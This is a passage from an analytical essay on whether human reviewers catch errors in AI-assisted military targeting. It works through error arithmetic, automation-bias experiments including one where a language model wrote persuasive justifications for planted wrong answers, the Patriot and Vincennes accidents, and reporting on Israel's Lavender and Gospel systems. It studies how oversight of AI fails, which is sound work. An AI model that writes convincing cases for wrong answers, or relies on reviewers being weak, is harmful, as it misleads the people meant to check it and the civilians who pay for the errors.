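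Engineers choose a from five fixed levels. With k at 10 percent, the chance of a second failure is 14.5 percent at low dependence, 23 percent at moderate and 55 percent at high. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the method's inventors assigned the levels without a documented basis and recommended revising them, but that engineers have used them unrevised for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated dependence from students operating a simulated reactor and got values from 20 to 100 percent for eight pairs of actions, which suggests that a single fixed value is a poor guess. The values cannot be applied to an analyst and a separate reviewer, because each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and the same student performed both actions.

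*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), which covers a related method, attributes repeated failure to a shared mindset. An operator who presses the wrong button by accident does not make the next person more likely to err, but a colleague who inherits an operator's misunderstanding of the situation will probably act on it too. A different crew or a long delay may not help, because a whole organisation can hold the same mistaken belief. New information can help, whatever its source, unless people explain it away. By this account, a second officer would catch a typing error in the depot's coordinates much more easily than a settled but mistaken belief that the depot is military.

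Whaley and Kelly also warn analysts not to assume dependence without a specific reason, such as a common database. They regard independence as normal between whole tasks, and two officers working in the same headquarters is not enough reason to depart from it.

Using a second AI as a checker has the same problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that agreement between two models is not enough to tell whether both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 percent of the time. Both will be wrong together in 1 percent of cases if their errors are independent, and in 10 percent if they always fail on the same cases. They will agree 82 percent of the time in the independent case and every time in the worst case, so a command could take reassurance from perfect agreement when the second model had caught none of the first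 one's errors.

Software and analysts can also make the same errors without sharing a database. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast screening, where lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. Both the software and the analyst may misread a heavily camouflaged vehicle or a blurred image. A reviewer can then do much worse at catching the software's mistakes than at judging an ordinary set of images, because the software has already handled most of the easy images correctly.

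### Chains of software and chains of approval

If a nomination depends on five independent software steps, each 95 percent reliable, all five succeed 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). Of 1,000 nominations, about 226 would contain at least one error. If a reviewer at the end rejects half of those and approves everything else, 113 of the 887 approved strikes, or 12.7 percent, would still contain an error.

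Placing an equally good reviewer after each step would reduce that only to 12.2 percent. The better reason to check early is that the evidence is still visible. A linguist can compare an intercepted message with its translation, but the officer at the end may see only a risk score based partly on that translation.

Wolf notes that in older procedures, soldiers usually had to either decide whether someone they encountered belonged to the enemy or recognise a particular person commanders had already chosen. Software that picks a name from records and later looks for that person has to make both judgments. If the software is right 90 percent of the time about membership and the tracking tool is right 90 percent of the time about who is in the house, both are right in 81 percent of cases. A reviewer who studies only the evidence of membership cannot catch a tracking error, such as someone else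 carrying the target's phone.

More approvals could catch more errors, though a planned strike already goes through half a dozen. Two independent reviewers who each catch half the errors together catch 75 percent, and five catch 97 percent. But if 40 of 100 errors come from data that all the reviewers use, and none of them catch those errors, five reviewers still miss about 42. And if each of the five can veto a strike and wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct nominations, only 59 percent of genuine targets are approved.

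People may also work less carefully when they know that others are checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this problem in a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed after reviews by more than 100 people, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the crash, though the crash alone cannot prove it.

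The benefit of adding reviewers depends on how much each addition reduces everyone's effectiveness. In Sagan's calculation, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If reviewers behaved that way, two would catch 84 percent of errors, four would catch 76 percent and six would catch none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that it is more plausible to multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 each time, in which case five reviewers would catch 92 percent. Bunn added that there were no public data on which assumption was right, and proposed measuring the effect in exercises. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Because the effect is disputed, the whole sequence of approvals should be tested together,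 since combining individual catch rates could give a badly misleading answer.

### More strikes, more errors

A force can lower its error rate and still make more errors if it makes more strikes. If it makes 100 strikes and 10 percent are wrong, it makes 10 wrong strikes. If better software and review cut the rate to 5 percent but the force now makes 1,000 strikes, it makes 50 wrong strikes. To get back to 10, it would have to cut the rate to 1 percent. If 90 percent of the targets the software proposes are valid, reviewers would have to catch 91 percent of the invalid ones to reach that rate.

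The United States carried out precision strikes in Iran at a higher rate than ever before in its modern history, and AI seemingly made that pace possible, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI. If 1 percent of the 13,000 targets that Maven reportedly helped to strike had been wrong, there would have been 130 wrong targets.

Whether the larger campaign is worse for civilians depends on why it is larger. The force that made 1,000 strikes hit 950 genuine targets, compared with 90 before. If it would have had to destroy all 950 anyway, doing so at the old error rate would have taken about 1,056 strikes and produced 106 wrong ones, so the new system avoids 56 of those errors. If it strikes more only because it can now find and approve more targets, the technology has led to 40 additional errors, which a commander would have to justify by what hitting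 the extra targets achieved.

Volume can also lower the catch rate, which is fixed in the formula. Ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts have 48 minutes per nomination if they receive 100 a day, and less than five if they receive 1,000. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists conditions for useful human review of software, one of which is that reviewers have more time to decide than a competent reviewer needs. If a nomination like the depot takes 20 minutes to review properly, the ten reviewers can get through 240 a day. A command that sends them 1,000 has to hire more reviewers, leave most nominations waiting or accept a lower catch rate.

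### When a check makes things worse

If a reviewer rejects a larger share of the software's wrong nominations than of its correct ones, the approved list always has a smaller share of errors than the software's original list. The check can still do harm if people accept worse software because a human reviews its output.

Suppose a command would require software to have 90 percent precision if no one reviewed its nominations, but accepts 80 percent because a person must approve each strike. Of 1,000 nominations, 200 are then wrong. If the reviewer catches 30 percent of those errors and approves all 800 correct nominations, 140 of the 940 approved strikes are wrong, or 14.9 percent. The better software would have been wrong 10 percent of the time without review, because accepting the weaker software added 100 errors and the reviewer removed only 60.

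The reviewer would have to catch 56 percent of the errors to break even. With the better software, the same reviewer, catching 30 percent of errors, would have lowered the error rate to 7.2 percent, so the calculation doesn't support abolishing review. It does support Khlaaf's demand that armed forces first set the standard for the software, without relying on a reviewer whose catch rate nobody has measured.

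Evidence from civilian government suggests that officials do reason this way. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, studied 41 policy documents and concluded that human oversight policies create a "false sense of security". The Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in software that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor detective work, although by the chief's own account the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that error rate, detectives would have to reject 99.5 percent of the false matches for nine in ten of the matches they accepted to be correct.

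Green's cases show officials defending flawed software by pointing to human discretion. The calculation assumes that those officials would otherwise have rejected the software, which the cases do not establish. Green also argues that if policymakers do not trust an algorithm without a significant number of human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. The US trial of a system with 44 percent precision is a counterexample, if its figures are right, because analysts with the software did better than analysts without it. A reviewed system should be compared with the realistic alternative. A force whose analysts are wrong 20 percent of the time on their own would still gain from a reviewed system that is wrong 14.9 percent of the time.

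Norman calls the general tendency overcompensation, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's guard force and found that overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but left the system with so little margin that a common failure could easily overwhelm it. A targeting cell that had relaxed its standards for software would be in a similar position if the reviewers' database were wrong.

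### Errors that do not do equal harm

The error rate counts every wrong strike equally, whether it hits an empty warehouse or a full apartment block. Suppose that 95 of 100 wrong nominations would each kill one civilian and the other five would each kill 40, for a total of 295 deaths. A reviewer who catches 90 of the smaller errors and none of the large ones prevents 90 deaths. A reviewer who catches only the five large ones prevents 200, despite a catch rate of 5 percent rather than 90 percent.

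The calculations also omit civilians killed in attacks on genuine targets. Such an attack may violate the rule of proportionality even though the nomination was correct. And the calculations don't count the harm that can result when a reviewer rejects a correct nomination, such as deaths caused by an enemy rocket crew that escapes.

A reviewer could account for these differences by changing the criterion from case to case. If a wrongful strike would be nine times as bad as letting a genuine target go, the reviewer should reject any nomination with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it would be 99 times as bad, because the building may be full of families, the limit falls to 1 percent. With software that is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer would then need strong evidence from another source before approving the strike.

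## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Armed forces do not publish how often their reviewers catch mistakes. The closest substitutes are experiments in which researchers give people advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often people follow it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report one such experiment with future US Army officers, which they describe as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

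### West Point cadets and enemy aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed a survey that took about 12 minutes. They had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile by comparing the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail with a guide. They started with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In the first five of these, the researchers obscured part of the aircraft but left enough visible to work out the answer. In the last five, they hid one feature completely.

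After giving a first answer, the cadet usually received a recommendation and could keep the answer or change it. The recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They randomly varied the source, its description and whether the advice was correct. In about one round in nine, they gave no advice and the first answer was final.

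For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university. These civilians had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The main results cover only the easier rounds in which the advice came from the AI, because participants could see in those rounds that the advice was wrong.

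| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Those switches as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted rate in rounds where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two percentages for each group differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9 percent is a share of all 516 cadet rounds, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. It therefore makes the cadets look about twice as resistant to wrong advice as they were. The 8.3 percent comes from a statistical model that includes only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Without those adjustments, the figure is 7.8 percent, or 20 switches in about 258 rounds.

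The other 92 percent of the AI's errors can include some that the cadets missed, because Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they change an answer. A cadet who had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and then got the same wrong answer from the AI, had nothing to change, so the error remained but did not count as automation bias.

The cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally good, about 59 of the AI's 258 wrong recommendations agreed with a mistake the cadet had already made. With the 20 switches included, the cadets let about 79 errors through and caught roughly 70 percent of the AI's errors. By the same calculation, the civilians, who scored only 52 percent in practice, caught about a third. The timed rounds differed from practice, so the true figures could be quite different. But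 on these estimates, the gap between the groups comes mostly from how well they recognised aircraft unaided, and less from how readily they deferred to the AI.

### The algorithm aversion figure

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. These figures are almost certainly too high. The cadets' 44.4 percent is 229 rounds, and the AI gave correct advice in only about 258. If that count were right, the cadets would have rejected correct advice 89 percent of the time, which could happen only if nearly all their first answers had been wrong.

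The 229 probably include every round in which the advice was right and the cadet did not switch, even if the cadet had agreed with the AI from the start. Based again on the practice scores, only about 59 of the cadets' answers needed correcting, and the cadets corrected about 29 of them. On that estimate, they rejected about half of the advice that would have corrected a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but their comparison of aversion with bias still depends on that measure.

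The AI's advice was right half the time, which is no better than chance when there are only two possible answers. The participants did not know this, but anyone who worked it out would have been right to ignore the AI entirely, and the study would have recorded that person as averse to algorithms.

The same problem affects one of the more encouraging findings. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. An officer who hears that targeting software has been extensively tested, but hasn't seen the results, is in much the same position as the cadets.

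### What the cadets' advantage can and cannot explain

The study does not establish that military education made the cadets more resistant, because they differed from the civilians in many other ways. They were mostly men, all attended the same American academy, and answered three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. They also knew more about AI, but in the statistical model neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit.

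Every participant judged the aircraft before hearing from the AI. This matters for targeting because a reviewer there often starts from a nomination that software has already produced, and so has no first answer to defend. An officer who opens a file that describes the fuel depot on the edge of town as a military site may read the satellite pictures as confirmation, although the same pictures without the label would have suggested a supplier of petrol stations.

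The experiment also covered only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. It did not cover errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no warning. For example, software meant to flag civilian vehicles might miss the petrol lorries queuing at the depot, and a reviewer who counts on a warning might not look for them. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors because participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice.

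Lauren Kahn, the study's lead author, agrees with Green that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), she is more hopeful than Green about training and testing, because armed forces have far more control over the people who use their systems than a software company has over its customers.

Her earlier survey with Horowitz suggests that a little knowledge of AI may be worse than none. People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle of the scale and 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand.

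However, the curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the change was an improvement. It also depends on relatively few people at the expert end, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was 0.86. A smaller but more useful result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that were corrections rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. This suggests that knowing more about AI helped people choose when to rely on it.

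### When the machine stays silent

Psychologists had measured errors of omission in the 1990s. Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and two colleagues had 80 students use a simple flight simulator, where they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded when the aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

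Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65 percent of its wrong instructions, which means they caught only about 35 percent. Conditions were very favourable in one respect, because the gauges were always right and a glance at them would have exposed the wrong instructions.

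Skitka writes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, that only one student resisted all six of the aid's wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one. On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Although they expected more errors than the aid made, they followed most of its wrong instructions, so a warning that software makes mistakes may do little on its own.

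Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped with the many events it got right. Targeting software could likewise improve an armed force's average performance while making staff worse at the cases where the software fails. A missed gauge in the simulator did no harm, but whether the trade-off is worthwhile in targeting depends on how much harm the failures cause.

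Skitka's group then tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction, or ordering students to check every instruction before following it. Students followed fewer wrong instructions when the researchers explained the two kinds of error to them in advance, an average of 2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training. This raised the catch rate from 36 to 57 percent, but the explanation did not reduce omissions.

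The result for pairs suggests that adding another reviewer may not fix a weak check, but the evidence is limited. The second student had to do multiplication problems while helping to watch the instruments, and with 48 pairs the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Trained pilots have made the same kind of error. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

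*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of such errors, distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting readily available evidence. In the strong form, they follow it despite knowing of evidence against it. More time and a better display could help an officer who has not looked at the depot's delivery records, but extra time would not help one who has read them and still defers to the software.

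### Judging first and judging second

Medical studies give some idea of how much the order of work matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

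Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. They therefore overcame wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced radiologists, but still misjudged most of the mammograms that came with one. The suggestions were simulated and three in ten of the later ones were wrong, so according to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice.

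In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study, people gave a diagnosis before they saw any AI feedback. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the fall was 9.6 points. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far less than in the mammogram study, which fits the idea that a first judgement protects people by giving them something to compare with the machine's answer. But the two studies used different images and readers. A proper test would give the same cases to similar people and vary only whether they made a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's answer.

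Committing to an answer first is not enough to ensure that people catch a machine's mistakes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play a drone operator. Participants saw eight images, each for less than a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then reconsider their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

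In the first of the two experiments, 135 participants initially answered correctly 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy dropped to 53.8 percent, barely better than chance, even though they had been reminded before the task that mistakes could kill children. People who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse than those who had first identified enemies.

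The cadets seem to have been much harder to sway. If about 199 of their first answers were right when the AI was wrong, the 20 switches are roughly 10 percent. The most likely reason for the difference is that the cadets could check a picture and a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image. Holbrook's participants who switched to the robot's answer had also been less sure of their first answer (49 on a scale of 100) than those who kept theirs (66). Although Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to reproduce military targeting, it resembles the situation of an officer who must approve a strike based on a source that nobody can consult again, such as a telephone call that has ended or a vehicle that has driven away.

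### Checking what a language model writes

Older experiments mostly used warnings and labels, but a language model can also supply an argument. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had participants check answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it had found. The researchers made 30 percent of the answers wrong but plausible.

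Some participants checked the answers against the full article. Others saw the three paragraphs a search program rated most relevant, and a third group saw an explanation written by a language model. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. Participants with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, but those who read explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors. This problem seemed to get worse when the answers were complicated, and Irons and colleagues suggest going back to the full source in such cases.

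The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. Sometimes it explained why the answer was wrong, and they kept those explanations in the study. A model told to look for faults might have helped people more. But the setup is close to a plausible use in targeting, where one model proposes that the depot is military and another drafts the brief explaining why. On this evidence, the officer would be better off with the three most relevant intelligence reports than with the brief, as long as the reports are correct.

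Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants and found that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Very technical or very simple explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Putting more effort into verification did reduce over-reliance, so Romeo and Conti recommend designs that push people to check for themselves.

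Professional training does not seem to make relying on language models safe. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias in their diagnoses when a language model gave them wrong advice.

Checking everything is also tiresome. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to oversee a language model's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the model was weak and concentrate on those answers. The workshops did not measure how many errors anyone caught, and the preferred strategy risks missing mistakes where nobody expects them. Still, a reviewer who is bored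 and sees no point in the work is unlikely to stay alert through a long shift.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two military accidents are standard examples of the opposite ways people can fail. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn blame both human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for recognising friendly aircraft both failed, and units routinely left the automated settings in place.

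The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

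This complicates the usual view that automation bias caused the accidents. Kahn and colleagues point out that if commanders write procedures instructing people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders are at fault. An operator who follows those procedures may not be biased at all. Most experiments test individuals outside any unit or chain of command, so they could easily miss this source of error.

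In the other accident, in July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present it as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports the narrower claim that Aegis had information from which a calmer crew might have recognised an airliner, not that it told them the aircraft was one. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but people in the combat centre reported that it was descending towards them and connected it with a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an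 attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data.

The Vincennes is therefore a good example of people misreading correct data because they already believe they are under attack, rather than because they distrust the machine. This matters for proposals to have reviewers form their own view first, because a first judgement protects against a machine's errors only if it is reasonably good. A crew that has already reached the wrong conclusion can hold on to it even when the machine is right.

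### What raises and lowers the catch rate

Better software may make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The review also linked over-reliance to how hard it is to verify the machine's output.

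Armed forces still have good reason to prefer more accurate software, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system gets 200 of 1,000 nominations wrong and its reviewers catch half of the errors, so 100 get through. A better system gets 50 wrong, and its more complacent reviewers catch only a fifth, so 40 get through. The better system is much safer because the software makes fewer errors, but its reviewers stop only 10 errors instead of 100. A command that adopted it could no longer accurately describe its reviewers as the main safeguard.

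| Condition | Likely effect on the catch rate | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the reviewer can check directly | Raises it | Cadets resisted wrong advice far more often than Holbrook's participants | The tasks and participants differed |
| A judgement before seeing the machine's answer | Probably raises it | Wrong advice cost less in the radiography study than with mammograms | Neither study isolated the order |
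| Skill at the underlying task | Raises it | Experienced radiologists; cadets' practice scores | Experts still missed many errors |
| Training about specific automation errors | Raises it for wrong advice; no effect on omissions | Skitka's second experiment | Students in a simple simulator |
| Source passages in place of an AI explanation | Raises it | Irons and colleagues | The model had instructions to justify its answers |
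| A reminder to verify, or a second person | No detectable change | Skitka's second experiment | Small groups and a distracted partner |
| Consistently accurate software | Lowers it | Lyell and Coiera's review | Total errors may still fall |

These experiments may overstate how often reviewers would catch the errors of accurate targeting software, because the participants saw so many mistakes. The AI was wrong half the time in the West Point study, three times in ten in the test by Irons and colleagues, and in 12 of 100 events in Skitka's simulator. A reviewer whose software is right 98 percent of the time would see one wrong nomination in 50, perhaps after weeks without noticing any. If long runs of correct output make people less watchful, that reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did, even with the same skill and evidence.

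## Review at speed and in large numbers: Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed public account of how reviewers handled AI-generated target nominations in a war comes from Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had used AI to generate targets. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

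### How Lavender made a list

According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, then looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In December 2024, The Washington Post described similar scoring after interviewing more than a dozen people, many of them anonymously. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequent changes of address and phone number.

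Some civilians can receive high scores because they resemble known militants. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their patterns of communication were similar. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If he was right, Lavender was trained to treat some civilian habits as signs of membership in a militant group, and would have done so when scoring the whole population.

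Someone also had to decide how high a score made a person a target. Four of the officers said Lavender marked about 37,000 people as possible targets, a figure that does not show how many were attacked. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said this was the peak and that the number depended on "where you set the bar".

The army needed such a long list because it had changed its policy. In earlier wars, the officers said, it bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior, and analysts built the case against each of these few dozen people by hand. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever their rank. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so the army turned to software to find them.

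### Gospel and generative AI

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), a system often mentioned with Lavender, nominates buildings, tunnels and other fixed sites. According to the Post, it combines estimates from many algorithms. An analyst vets its recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". In one case, engineers trained image recognition software to search thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst can check for the fabric by looking at the photograph, but Lavender's nominations are harder to review because no photograph shows whether a man belongs to an armed group.

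The Israeli military said its goal for Gospel was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification, according to the Northeast Herald. Complete agreement would be hard to interpret, because reviewers who approved everything without checking would also produce it.

There is no public evidence that either system is generative AI. Their users describe software that scores and classifies existing data, and the Post dates Lavender to 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. AP (2025) found that the Israeli military also uses commercial AI, and that its use of Microsoft and OpenAI products in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the level before the October attack. But that finding does not connect those products to Lavender, and Lavender's reported error rate is not evidence about language models.

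### What the 90 percent measured

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists of junior militants without examining the intelligence behind them. The often-quoted error rate of 10 percent comes from this check and applies only to people Lavender had selected, because the sample included no one else.

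What the checkers counted as correct matters more than the size of their sample. With 300 names, chance would move the result by only three or four percentage points in either direction. But affiliation with Hamas is a broader category than membership of its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without belonging to that wing. If the checkers relied on the same intelligence as the software, they would also have missed any errors in that intelligence.

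The result also applies only to the cut-off score in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, staff attacked people with lower scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20,000 people scored above the original cut-off and 90 percent of them were militants, and that a lower cut-off added 17,000 people, of whom only 60 percent were militants. The list would then contain 8,800 wrong names, but applying the 10 percent error rate to all 37,000 would give only 3,700. Multiplying the two reported numbers therefore does not give a reliable count of misidentified people.

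### Twenty seconds and one question

The officers said that the only identity check before bombing a junior militant was whether the target was male. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because neither group had women in its military wing. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, enough to tell a man's voice from a woman's, and that he had "zero added value as a human". Officers spent more time on senior commanders.

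This check could catch very few of the errors that B. described. He said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and 10 of those are women. A reviewer who always identifies sex correctly would remove the 10 women but approve the other 90 wrong names along with the 900 correct ones. The share of wrong names would fall only from 10 percent of nominations to 9.1 percent of approvals.

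The 20-second check was only one part of the process. Approval also depended on an assessment of civilian harm, although the officers said that in the first weeks the army set a general limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and did not weigh each case. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. One source said that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, a decision that may have mattered more than the 20-second checks.

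The officers' accounts do not fully agree on timing. The army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another source recalled that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the target list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. It is therefore unclear how long officers worked this way or how many names they approved.

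### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and the military must assess the expected advantage and civilian harm for each one individually.

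The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, in footage obtained by +972 Magazine, by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said that staff rank the results and choose a threshold. He also stressed that people make the decisions. Because the lecture took place before the events in dispute, it supports the claim that Israel scored people but not the claim that officers approved targets in seconds.

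The two sides' accounts of review differ partly because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Analysts in a busy targeting room can skip an independent examination even when a directive requires it. The military could answer the officers much better with figures on how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected than by citing a directive.

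In a longer statement on Gospel and Lavender, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) objects that the media reports rely on unidentified sources. The criticism is fair, but according to the Post, describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so few witnesses are likely to give their names. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems, although the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

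### What later reporting adds

The Post reported that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, so even the shortest review was nine times as long as B.'s. It also reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in a "target factory".

But the Post also supports the most damaging part of +972 Magazine's account. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. The two investigations may have shared some sources, so they are not necessarily independent.

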